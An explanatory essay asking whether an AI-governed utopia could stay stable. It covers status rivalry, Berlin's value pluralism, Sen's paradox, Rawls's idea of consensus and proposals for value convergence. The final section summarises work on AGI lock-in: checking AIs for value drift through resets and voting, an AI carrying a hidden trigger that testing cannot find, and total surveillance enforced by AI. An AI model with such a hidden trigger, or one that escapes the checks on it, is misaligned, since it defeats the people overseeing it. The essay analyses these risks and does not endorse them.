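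As a psychological prediction, this means that some people would damage an order that serves them well, even if it hurt them too, and that enough others would join them to matter. Many readers of the novel recognize the impulse, so it is easy to believe that some people would act on it. But Dostoevsky invented the narrator to attack a rival's ideas, and a convincing character is not evidence of how many people would act like him. The underground man doesn't overthrow anything. He quarrels with acquaintances, humiliates a woman who is kind to him, and retreats to his room.

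The experiments on spite offer limited support for the idea that people would rebel against a system that looked after them. A few people seem to enjoy destruction for its own sake, but in the experiments they were hurting a stranger, and nobody tested whether they could recruit others.

In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama followed Plato and Hegel in arguing that people want recognition as well as comfort. Some want to be recognized as equals, and a liberal democracy can grant that to everyone. It cannot do the same for those who want to be recognized as superior. If people who want to be superior inherit a just society, Fukuyama wrote, they may fight against justice itself, because they are bored and need something to struggle for.

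He offered historical examples, including the crowds who welcomed war in 1914 after decades of peace, and the French students who rebelled in 1968 in one of the freest and richest countries in the world. Neither clearly supports his prediction. In *The Spirit of 1914* (2000), the historian Jeffrey Verhey found that enthusiasm for the war in Germany was far from universal, and that the news frightened or depressed many people. The French students objected to overcrowded universities and the Vietnam War, and the millions of workers who went on strike that spring wanted better pay. The French protests do support one part of the prediction, since they began with a small number of students and spread to much of the country within weeks. Even so, the constitution survived, and the government's supporters won the election in June.

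### Life in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom examines a world in which boredom of this kind could be universal. He calls this world "post-instrumental", meaning that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton explains in his review that this goes further than an end to scarcity or paid work, because AI could do almost anything better than people can, including improving people's own lives. Bostrom also assumes that technology has made human nature fully malleable.

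Bostrom's book is about meaning rather than conflict. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* reports that it only briefly discusses status and other goods that are scarce by nature, and jokes that people who miss out on them would have to settle for planet-sized palaces and eternal bliss. Hanson complains that Bostrom says little about honour or the pleasures of conquest, which mattered a lot to people in other times and places. Still, several of Bostrom's solutions to boredom could also address rivalry.

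Games are the most familiar example. People could still climb Everest or compete in sports, and knowing that a machine could do better need not spoil this. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still play and watch chess. Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons for doubt. If scientists could calculate exactly how much each person would lift after a year of training, a weightlifting contest would hold little suspense, and if athletes had robot bodies, the richest might buy the best one. Handicaps and chance could restore some uncertainty, but people would then argue about how to set the handicaps.

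Games give the desire to beat others a harmless outlet, but they don't remove it. Fukuyama thought that sport, business and dangerous hobbies such as rock climbing already did this in peaceful democracies, but he doubted that they would satisfy everyone. Someone who wants to risk his life for a cause may find a tournament trivial. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where utopia doesn't apply and a climber who falls really dies, but these would still not give him a cause. Dostoevsky's underground man, who rebels to prove that his actions can't be calculated in advance, would be even harder to please, because an AI that set aside a zone for rebels would already have predicted his rebellion.

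Bostrom also considers artificial purposes. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb matters to someone. Astral Codex Ten calls this gimmicky and prefers Bostrom's examples of ritual and honouring the dead, which nobody can hand over to a machine. Such purposes might remove the boredom that Fukuyama feared, but they offer nothing to people who want to be superior to others.

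In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that differences in self-esteem would do less harm in a society where people disagreed about which abilities mattered. People can't all rise in the same ranking, but they can create more rankings. Suppose everyone belonged to 100 groups of 100 people, each with its own ranking. There would be as many groups as people, and so an average of one first place per person. A few talented people might take many of these places, but most people could find something they did well.

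Having many separate status hierarchies could satisfy the desire for status in people who care only about their standing among friends or fellow enthusiasts, but not in those who also compare the hierarchies with one another. A chess champion may be content until he notices that the whole city admires only footballers. And only one person can be the most powerful in the world, however many hierarchies there are. Drexler also regards the desire for power over others as a problem that greater wealth doesn't solve. If a superintelligence took instructions from people, the right to give them would be the most valuable positional good ever.

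The most radical proposal is to change what people want, and it is the only one that would entirely remove the motive to fight over rank. Bostrom suggests that if all else fails, safe technology could keep people in constant bliss. But people who enjoy dominating others would be the least likely to volunteer. If 99.9% of ten billion people gave up the desire to dominate, ten million would still have it, and they would live among people with little wish to compete with them.

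The technology would also create something new to fight over. Parents and governments already argue about what schools should teach. If they could choose what the next generation would want, every group would have a reason to choose before its rivals did.

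## Does value pluralism rule out a stable utopia?

If there were one right answer to what people should want, and a superintelligence could find it, rival groups would have less reason to race to shape the next generation. The Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), the best-known defender of value pluralism, denied that such an answer exists. He thought value pluralism made the idea of a perfect society incoherent. If he was right, no AI could build one. But a society doesn't have to be perfect to last, and people may put up with arrangements that none of them would call ideal.

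### Berlin's argument

Berlin opposed a view he called monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he took monists to believe that every genuine question has exactly one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers are compatible. A utopia would then be a society whose members had found the answers and lived by them. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969, first given as a lecture in 1958), Berlin wrote that once people agree about ends, only technical questions about means remain, and experts or machines could settle those. A superintelligence would be ideally suited to settling them.

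He summed up his case against monism in *On the pursuit of the ideal* (1988), a speech he gave on receiving a prize in Turin. The argument has four steps.

1. There are many ultimate values, meaning things worth having for their own sake, such as liberty, equality, justice, mercy, knowledge and happiness.
2. Some of them cannot be fully realized together. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak unprotected, and a judge who always gives offenders exactly what they deserve can never show mercy.
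3. No common measure ranks them all. Nobody can work out in general how much liberty a given amount of equality is worth, and no value takes priority in every case.
4. A perfect society would have to realize every value in full or strike the single best balance between them. Clashes between values make full realization impossible, and without a common measure there may be no best balance.

Berlin mostly attacked the hope of realizing every value in full. A defender of utopia can give up that hope and still call a society perfect if it makes the best possible compromise between values.

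Berlin thought that only some values clash. In a 1997 letter that his editor Henry Hardy published in *Taking Pluralism Seriously* (2003), he wrote that happiness is compatible with liberty, and knowledge with equality. But a single unavoidable clash is enough to make it impossible to realize all values fully.

*The One and the Many*, an article in First Things, points out that Berlin occasionally limited his conclusion to "terrestrial terms". A superintelligence might change those conditions. Judges have to choose between justice and mercy only because people commit crimes, so an AI that prevented crime would spare them the choice. Berlin thought that removing such conflicts for good would require changing the values so much that they became different ones. This is plausible for spontaneity and careful planning, since nobody can plan an evening in detail and also improvise it. It is less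 convincing for values that people need only when something has gone wrong, since few people would want to preserve a disease so that doctors could keep showing courage.

### Conflict, incommensurability and disagreement

Berlin's claims that values conflict and are incommensurable are easy to confuse with the claim that people disagree. Two values conflict if more of one sometimes means less of the other. They are incommensurable if there is no common measure of how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. Disagreement is between people, and it can be about values or anything else.

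Each of these can occur alone. Someone may have to choose between sleep and parties but know exactly how much sleep a good party is worth to her. A couple may believe there is no best balance between work and family, and still choose the same balance. Two people who care only about happiness may disagree about whether a new tax will increase it. Disagreement matters most for stability, because a clash between values can't bring down a government unless people take sides.

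Incommensurability also comes in different strengths, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls weak, moderate and radical. How much a superintelligence would have left to do depends greatly on which of these holds.

| Strength | What it means | What a superintelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Values have no numerical exchange rate, but one order of importance holds in every case | Apply that order |
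| Moderate | No scale or principle measures all values, but people can still compare them in particular cases | Judge each case well, without being able to show that every other answer is unreasonable |
| Radical | Nobody can compare values at all | Establish the facts, then do no better than a coin toss |

Berlin rejected the weak version, and scholars dispute which of the others he held. The radical version is hard to believe, because almost everyone would accept a trivial loss of privacy to save a million lives and would not think the choice arbitrary. Under the moderate version, a superintelligence could still be a much wiser judge than any human, but reasonable people could sometimes reject its verdicts.

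### What more intelligence can do

Suppose an AI could build any of four societies. The table scores each for liberty and equality. The scores only rank the societies on each value, so a point of liberty doesn't equal any fixed number of points of equality.

| Society | Liberty | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 3 |
| X | 6 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 9 |
| Z | 8 | 2 |

Choosing Z would be a mistake, because W has more of both values. Real societies probably make many mistakes of this kind. A court system that keeps people waiting years for trial deprives innocent people of liberty and also lets the evidence against the guilty weaken. An AI that corrected such mistakes could do much good without settling any dispute about values.

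The choice between W, X and Y is different, because none of them has more of both values than another. Adding up the columns requires first deciding how much each value counts. If liberty counts double, W comes first with 21 points and Y last with 15. If equality counts double, the order is reversed. In mathematical terms, W, X and Y are all "maximal", because no available option beats them. None is "greatest", as Berlin's perfect society would have to be, because none is at least as good as all the others in every respect.

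A cleverer AI might discover a society that scored 12 on both, which would beat all four. If it also discovered one that scored 18 and 6, people would face the same kind of choice again, only with higher scores. They might care less about it, since someone who already has plenty of liberty may not mind missing a little more. Roberts accepts that greater resources can settle some disagreements about values, but he thinks technology can't settle others, such as the dispute over abortion. But even there, an artificial womb could let a woman end a pregnancy without ending the life of the foetus, which might satisfy some people on each side. Others would still argue about whether she may refuse to have a genetic child at all.

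### Two people and one book

No AI, however intelligent, can follow principles that contradict each other. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that even two principles that look modest can contradict each other. The weak Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Minimal liberalism holds that at least two people should each get to decide some private matter, such as the colour of their bedroom walls.

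Sen's example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would rather make Prude read it.

| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | First | Last |
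| Prude reads it | Second | First |
| Lewd reads it | Last | Second |

What Prude reads is his own business, so his preference decides whether he or nobody should read the book. He prefers that nobody read it, so nobody should. By the same reasoning, it is better for Lewd to read it than for nobody to. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. Society must therefore rank "nobody" above "Prude", "Prude" above "Lewd", and "Lewd" above "nobody". An essay on Econlib explains that these preferences form a cycle.

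Whatever the AI does, it violates one of the principles. If it gives the book to nobody, it overrides Lewd's choice about his own reading. If it gives the book to Prude, it overrides Prude's choice about his. If it gives the book to Lewd, both men would have preferred that Prude get it.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people could give up their rights by agreement. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and both would be better off than if Lewd read it. But Prude would do better still by leaving the book unread and claiming to have read it. To solve this commitment problem, the AI would have to monitor what people read in private, which conflicts with the aim of protecting private choices.

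Alternatively, the AI could ignore people's preferences about other people's private lives. Lewd would then read the book, and the AI would refuse a change that both men wanted. The AI probably could not rely on such preferences never arising, since people care about what their neighbours eat, watch and worship. Christian List's *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (2004) shows that a similar paradox affects a rival "republican" account of freedom, and that some of the usual solutions are less readily available there.

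Sen's paradox shows that no AI can guarantee that it will always both respect private choices and give people whatever they unanimously want. This conflict doesn't by itself make a society unstable, because two neighbours can live in peace for decades even if each disapproves of what the other reads.

### The monist's reply

Some philosophers think that weighing values against each other is difficult but not impossible, as Berlin believed it was. Utilitarians, for example, hold that liberty and equality matter only because they affect well-being. People also compare values all the time, as when a government decides how much to spend on safer roads and so in effect puts a price on a life.

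Economists can make this reply more exact. If a person can rank any two options, and her rankings are never circular and have no sudden jumps, then each option can be given a single number so that she always prefers the option with the higher number. If she can rank every mixture of liberty and equality in this way, she acts as though she had a common measure for them, whether or not she believes in one.

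The pluralist can answer that people often can't rank two options. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) discusses a person choosing between careers in law and music. Suppose she thinks neither would be better for her. If they were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for lawyers would make law the better choice. But even with the extra £100, she still thinks neither is better. So the careers were not equal, and no single scale explains her judgement.

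The monist may say that the person choosing doesn't know enough about the two careers, and that £100 is too small to outweigh her uncertainty. A superintelligence could help settle this by telling her everything relevant about both. If she still couldn't rank them, ignorance would be a poor explanation.

Even a proof of value monism would not make a utopia stable, because people would still have to accept the proof. A government that announced the correct way to weigh liberty against equality might face the same opposition as a government that chose the weights arbitrarily.

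### The charge of relativism

Other critics, including the political philosopher Leo Strauss and the historian Arnaldo Momigliano, argued that Berlin's pluralism was really relativism, the view that values are valid only relative to a culture or a person's tastes. If so, "utopia" would mean only a society its members liked, and nobody could criticize an AI that raised people to like tyranny.

Berlin compared relativism to one person liking coffee with milk and another liking it black, with neither able to understand the other. He thought values differ from tastes because people can understand what attracts others to a way of life they reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who takes milk can easily understand someone who doesn't, so being able to understand each other's values doesn't show that they are more than tastes.

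Berlin's other, stronger reply is that all human beings share a core of values, which explains why they can agree in condemning slavery, ritual murder and the Nazi gas chambers. Under pluralism, a question can have more than one right answer and still have wrong ones. In the table of four societies, for example, W has more of both values than Z, so it is better no matter how much each value counts.

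Sutrop (2020) argues in *Challenges of Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* that people are unlikely to agree on what they want from AI but may be able to agree on what they don't want, so designers should start there. Berlin likewise thought that the first duty of public life is to avoid extreme suffering.

People would probably agree on a list of evils more easily than on a plan for utopia, but the list might be short. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, which some consider a moral catastrophe and others consider an acceptable way to produce food. Such disagreements matter if a society's peace depends on everyone accepting the same list, because omitting a disputed practice may be as controversial as including it.

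### From "not perfect" to "not stable"

Berlin's argument is a serious problem for utopians who believe in a final state with nothing left to correct, but it doesn't show that a society as good as anyone can make it would collapse. Such a society could last for thousands of years even if others were equally defensible. To conclude that it wouldn't last, we would also have to assume that people who prefer an alternative will try to replace the existing society and eventually succeed.

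Berlin expected compromise rather than collapse. He hoped that societies could balance competing claims in a "precarious equilibrium" that spares people desperate choices, but he never claimed that this balance would maintain itself.

Incommensurability might even make a society more stable. If a society already lives by X, supporters of Y can't prove that Y is better, so they have a weaker argument that a revolution is worth the losses and danger. Supporters of X can't prove that X is better either, but they don't have to change anything.

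On the other hand, incommensurability can lead a society to make itself worse through a series of reasonable steps. Suppose it moves from W to Y, which has more equality but less liberty and is neither better nor worse overall. A later generation, wanting more liberty, moves from Y to Z, which is also neither better nor worse than Y overall. The society now has less liberty and less equality than it had under W, although no generation chose something worse than what it had. An AI that remembered W could prevent this by pointing out, before the second move, that W offers more of both than Z.

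Pluralism also doesn't determine what kind of stable society an AI should build. Berlin thought it supported liberalism, because if there is often no single right way to live, rulers can't justify forcing people into one by claiming to know best, and people have good reason to want to choose for themselves. The philosopher John Gray accepts pluralism but rejects this conclusion, because he thinks liberty is only one value among many, and some societies may reasonably rank it lower. George Crowder once argued that liberalism follows from pluralism alone, but now thinks it does only in modern conditions.

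### Rawls on truces and consensus

The American philosopher John Rawls focused on disagreement between people. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how a just society could last when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral views. He expected such disagreement in any free society and thought much of it was reasonable. Evidence is often complex, concepts are vague, and people who agree about what matters may still weigh it differently because they have led different lives. Rawls concluded that a state could unite its citizens behind a single view of life only by oppressing them.

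A superintelligence could do something about complex evidence and vague concepts. It couldn't make everyone weigh things alike without also making their lives alike.

Rawls described two ways in which people who disagree might live in peace. One is a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while neither side is strong enough to win. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, either side would have stopped if it had become strong enough.

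The other is an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles for different moral reasons. A Christian may support freedom of conscience because she thinks God wants people to believe freely, a follower of Kant because he values autonomy, and a utilitarian because she expects it to make people happier. Because they each think the principle is right, they will keep supporting it even if their own group becomes strong enough to impose its views. Rawls called a society of this kind stable "for the right reasons".

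We can therefore tell a truce from a consensus by asking what a group would do if it gained power. Only the consensus is fully stable by acceptance.

Rawls thought a truce could gradually become a consensus. People accept toleration reluctantly, find that it works, and adjust their other beliefs to fit. Their children grow up thinking it is fair. The Catholic Church resisted religious freedom for centuries, but in 1965 the Second Vatican Council endorsed it on the grounds of human dignity.

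An AI could enforce a truce for long enough to let people develop a commitment to toleration, but it might also prevent them from developing one. People who have to maintain a truce themselves learn to bargain with opponents and to keep promises when it is inconvenient. If the AI did this work for them, they might never become committed to toleration. Because nobody could overturn the truce, people also wouldn't find out how many of them still wanted to.

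Critics doubt that a consensus would include enough people. Rawls knew that some people would reject it, and he thought a just society had to keep them in check, as it does war and disease. Hardy worries especially about monist creeds, whose followers think they have the only true answer for everyone. He compares them to the thief in the nursery rhyme "Tinker, tailor, soldier, sailor", the only character whose occupation requires trespassing on the others. He doesn't want to suppress these creeds, but he thinks they don't belong permanently in a plural society and hopes they will wither away.

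Rawls asks less of believers, who may regard their faith as the only true one provided they don't want the state to impose it. He seems to have been right about at least one large monist creed, since the Catholic Church accepted religious freedom at the Second Vatican Council without giving up its claim to be the true church. Small groups that regard toleration itself as a sin are a harder case.

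Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, raised a different objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), that people disagree about justice as much as they disagree about religion, and for similar reasons. If citizens can reasonably dispute how much the rich owe the poor, it is unclear why they should agree on principles of justice. Rawls later allowed that they might agree only on a family of liberal principles and continue to argue about which was best.

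Even a successful consensus would cover only the constitution and basic justice, so people could still live badly under it. A utopian who wants everyone to live well would need more agreement than Rawls thought a free society could reach.

### Hampshire on hearing the other side

Stuart Hampshire expected even less agreement than Rawls did. In *Justice Is Conflict* (1999), he argued that conflict is the normal state of both societies and individual minds, and that harmony is not a sign of health. He thought people with opposed ideas of the good could agree at most on a procedure, not on principles of justice. The procedure's basic rule is to hear the other side before deciding. Courts, parliaments and negotiators use some form of this rule, and so do individuals when they consider the reasons against something they want to do.

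On this view, people who lose a dispute need to think that somebody listened to their case and that they may win another time, but they don't need to think the result was right.

Research on fairness gives this some support. In a 1990 experiment, E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Students thought the procedure was fairest when they could give their opinion before the decision. Those who gave it afterwards, when it could change nothing, still thought the procedure was somewhat fairer than those who had no say. Being heard therefore seems to matter apart from its effect on the outcome. The result also suggests that rulers could keep people content with hearings that were only for show.

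A superintelligence would make Hampshire's rule that both sides must be heard unusually hard to uphold. Before anyone spoke, it might be able to predict both sides' arguments and reach a better decision than any court could. Skipping the hearing would save time, but the losers might then have no reason to accept the decision except that the AI had made it. If the AI held hearings whose results it already knew, people might come to see them as staged.

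Procedures aren't neutral either. The Habermas Machine's designers had to decide how much weight to give the minority, and every court or parliament needs a similar rule. People who agree to hear each other out can still disagree about who may speak, how to count votes and when a question is closed. Hampshire's proposal reduces how much people have to agree on but doesn't remove the need for agreement.

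### Would better-informed people agree?

Rawls and Hampshire took disagreement as given. Some people who think about superintelligence hope that disagreement would mostly disappear if everyone had enough knowledge and time to reflect. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act on those wishes that people shared. He called these shared wishes humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition".

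Yudkowsky described three ways the calculation could go wrong. The AI might be unable to predict what a person would want ("spread"). The person's improved wishes might contradict each other ("muddle"). Or they might be so far from her present wishes that she couldn't understand why she would ever have them ("distance"). In all these cases the AI should be more reluctant to act. It would also need more agreement to steer toward a narrower range of futures.

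The proposal allows people to disagree about some things. In an example that Tomasik (2017) quotes, everyone wants to avoid being eaten by an AI that turns all matter into paperclips, but people disagree about pizza toppings. The superintelligence should protect them from that AI and let them choose their own toppings.

Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, replies that many disagreements are not like pizza toppings. He lists several that might survive reflection:

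- whether people should be free to do evil
- whether they may create simulated worlds containing creatures that suffer
- whether a utopia would allow strip clubs and prostitution
- whether it should lock in its values or let them drift

Some of these disputes would be easier to settle than others. The dispute about strip clubs is partly about facts, such as whether they lead men to treat women worse, which an AI could investigate. Communities could also make different rules, as Robert Nozick proposed for disputes about how to live. But separation wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to simulated suffering, because the victims would be inside the other community's computers. It also wouldn't settle whether a civilization should lock in the values that govern everyone, because those values can't be fixed for some members and left to drift for the rest.

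People might also disagree about whether utopia should include humans. A comment in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to remain recognizably human with people who hope for a "worthy successor" with very different values, perhaps an AI. Both groups want to avoid catastrophe, but one group's ideal future might seem empty to the other.

The most thorough recent discussion is Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the researcher Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what is good and want to act on it. They think this is unlikely even in favourable conditions.

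Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people with different values already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that what matters is getting what you want will both want to cure malaria. But once technology has given everyone health and wealth, the two will have to decide what to use them for. The first might choose a state of undifferentiated bliss, in which there is little left to want, and the second would regard that as a disaster.

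Social pressure also makes people seem more alike than they are. The Mormon Church dropped polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. In an abundant society, people might face less pressure to conform because they would depend less on one another.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. If each takes *n* one-metre steps in random directions, they will typically end up about √(2*n*) metres apart, which is 10 metres after 50 steps and 100 metres after 5,000. If a superintelligence let people reflect for the equivalent of a million years, they would have time to take many steps, and their views could end up far apart.

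This comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers in the same direction. Mathematicians who think longer about a proof usually come to agree, because whether it contains a mistake doesn't depend on who is checking it. Whether ethics is similar depends partly on whether there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, as moral realists believe.

If realism is true, reflection is more likely to lead people to the same beliefs, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the truth would strike most people as very strange. Some might accept it and carry on as before, like people who believe they should give more to charity but don't. Others might avoid learning it if they expected it to change what they wanted.

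If moral realism is false, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason for different people to reach the same moral views through reflection. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. Without moral facts, each of these questions has many possible answers, and nothing would make people choose the same one. People would also have to decide how to reflect, including how much to trust their intuitions and how far to follow an argument away from their initial views.

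Moral philosophers are the nearest thing we have to a test of whether careful thought makes people's values converge. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 31% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, 32% deontology and 37% virtue ethics. This is evidence against easy convergence, but philosophers build careers by disagreeing, and each has had only a human lifetime to think. They also agree on many practical questions for different theoretical reasons, much as in Rawls's overlapping consensus.

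People might also ignore what their wiser selves would want. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who suspects that, after countless years of reflection, she could no longer justify buying her partner a birthday present instead of spending the money on a stranger. She would probably buy the present anyway. People may also choose AI advisers that help them pursue the values they already have, just as politicians appoint advisers who share their outlook.

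### Compromise without agreement

All this counts against a future that almost everyone would consider close to the best possible, the standard Moorhouse and MacAskill use. A stable society needs much less, because people only have to prefer it to the alternatives they could bring about, even if they disagree about nearly everything else.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about compromise than about convergence. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia, and a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get almost everything they wanted. Sometimes two groups can share the same resources. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

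Such deals work best between people who want different things. They are harder when both sides want to use all resources, each for its own purpose. Two groups that want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that mainly cares about nature.

Tomasik doubts that any compromise would be fair or last long. He expects the people who hold power when advanced AI arrives to get most of what they want, whatever the terms of the agreement. He also points out that democratic bargains keep changing because the parties to them do. He thinks a stable arrangement might eventually emerge, perhaps after thousands or millions of years, because software might be easier to hold to its goals than people are. But he doubts that it would reflect the range of values people have today.

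Bargaining also rewards threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her what she wants. If he gives in, he loses resources, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if bad things matter more than good ones, using even a small share of the world's resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the benefits of trade.

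An AI that enforced agreements would therefore have to distinguish threats from honest offers. A farmer who asks for money to stop keeping hens in cages is offering a trade if he would have kept them caged anyway, but he is making a threat if he bought the hens in order to be paid to stop. The hens and the price may be the same in both cases, so the AI would have to know whether he would have caged hens if nobody had been willing to pay him to stop.

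## Could an AI-run order keep itself in place for thousands of years?

An AI that enforced bargains between people with different values would have to stay in power and keep the same goals for as long as people wanted the bargains to last. No government has managed this for thousands of years. Invaders and rebels overthrew some, and others changed course when leaders died or new technology arrived. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could make an institution safe from all these threats. Such an institution would store its founders' values without loss, use AI systems to carry them out, check those systems for drift, and have enough power to stop any rival.

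They claim only that such an institution is technically feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. If they are right, a superintelligence could keep the peace among people who still disagreed about almost everything. But the same methods would preserve a tyranny just as well, and the AI could become a new cause of conflict.

### Storing values and carrying them out

People still read the Bible, but nobody can ask its writers what they would think of a new technology. An institution with advanced AI could store minds as well as texts. It might simulate its founders' brains in detail, or train an AI by having it question them at length about difficult cases. Centuries later, officials could start up the stored mind and ask it about a new case.

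Digital copies are easy to protect. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend keeping them in many places and replacing any that are damaged, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Computers can also correct errors in their calculations by doing each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The hardware needed for each operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a calculation with a trillion operations needs about twice as much hardware per operation as one with a million.

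Carrying out the values is harder. Human officials have ambitions of their own, so an AI with no aims except the institution's would be more reliable. But nobody knows how to ensure that an advanced AI has the goals its designers intended. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that alignment is unsolved but argues that a stable institution needs only an easier version of it. AI of about human ability would be enough. If the institution already dominated the world, its AIs wouldn't have to outperform unaligned rivals, so its engineers could use slow and expensive methods to check them. And the AIs' values would only have to be close to the founders', since one imperfect handover to an AI might change those values less than hundreds of handovers between human generations.

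Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think people could probably solve this easier problem with enough time and money. If nobody solves it before advanced AI spreads, they expect misaligned AIs to end up ruling the world.

Their reply is less helpful if the utopia needs a superintelligence. Many of their tests work because the testing AI is at least as capable as the AI it tests, so it can recognize any trick the other might try. An institution could keep this advantage by never improving its AI. If it wants a more capable one, they suggest improving the AI in small steps and having several fast testers check each new system. Nobody has shown that such a chain could reach superintelligence without letting a serious mistake through.

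### Keeping the values from drifting

People's values change when they are hungry, as they age, under social pressure, and when they hear new arguments. An AI needn't age or go hungry, but it has to keep learning if it is to govern a changing world. Error correction protects a program from damage, but an undamaged program may still learn something that changes its goals. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file that learning never changed, preserving the file would be enough to keep them stable. But human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that experience can alter, and an AI's values may be similar.

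*AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes several checks. The institution could reset an AI to a tested state after each task, before its values had much time to shift. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI and tell that copy only what it needed to know. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the United States Constitution means. The institution could also start several fresh copies and give each one the arguments in a different order. If their verdicts differed, the order would be affecting a decision that shouldn't depend on it. In long projects such as research, copies that had spent less time on the problem could review every new idea.

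These checks can't always distinguish drift from learning. Suppose founders in 1800, when hardly any women could vote, had told an AI to protect the rights of all citizens. By 1950, after following the arguments made since then, the AI might have concluded that women should have the vote. A fresh copy from 1800 might decide that the experienced AI had drifted, and reset it.

An institution that feared drift enough could forbid its AIs to consider any argument that had changed an AI's values, or it could halt philosophy and technology altogether. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that even incoherent values could survive this way. They also mention, as a possible exception to their argument, that if careful reflection leads every mind to the same values, an institution could keep different values only by refusing to reflect.

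### What a vote can correct

Random drift is the easiest kind to remove, because the institution can ask several AIs to judge the same case and follow the majority. Suppose each AI judges wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. With three AIs, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them err. The chance of this is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%. Two more AIs reduce it to about 0.001%.

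The result is very different if the AIs share a flaw. Suppose each AI still errs 1% of the time, but a tenth of its errors come from a flaw that makes all of them err together. Adding voters can then never bring the majority's error rate below 0.1%. Suppose also that the institution faces one decision a year that would destroy it if the majority got it wrong.

| AIs voting | Wrong verdicts, independent errors | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Wrong verdicts, a tenth of errors shared | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
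|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | 1% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | 0.12% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | 0.10% | 37% |
| 101 | Practically none | Practically 100% | 0.10% | 37% |

Copies of one AI would probably share many flaws, since they have the same program and the same training. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends using voting to correct drift only when the drift is effectively random, and notes that error correction relies on errors being independent. Independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but not when a meteor hits a computer and damages everything stored there at once. Keeping copies on several continents protects against the meteor, but not against a weakness in software that every copy runs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could protect itself from attack, because a single hack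 might do worldwide damage where power is centralized.

An institution could use AIs with different designs, which would have fewer flaws in common. But they might also interpret the founders' values differently, and then the institution would have to decide which interpretation was right.

Testing may not reveal a shared flaw either. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but if they are large enough, nobody today can work them out from their product. An AI could behave perfectly until someone showed it the two primes behind a particular product, and its testers would have no way to produce that input. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising an AI more closely whenever it meets something its testers couldn't have tried, and using tools that read its internal computations. They think an institution willing to pay for it could, more likely than not, eventually develop AI transparent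 enough for this.

### Holding on to power

The last part of the argument assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Loyal AIs would do all its essential work, so nobody could bring it down by striking or disobeying orders. People could harm it only by attacking it, and it could assign an AI to watch each of them. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly equal to a human brain's, or greater. Watching one person around the clock would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year. If the price fell sixfold each decade, the slowest rate the paper cites, the yearly cost would be about $400 after thirty years.

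Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space without permission. A society under even this much surveillance might not be a utopia.

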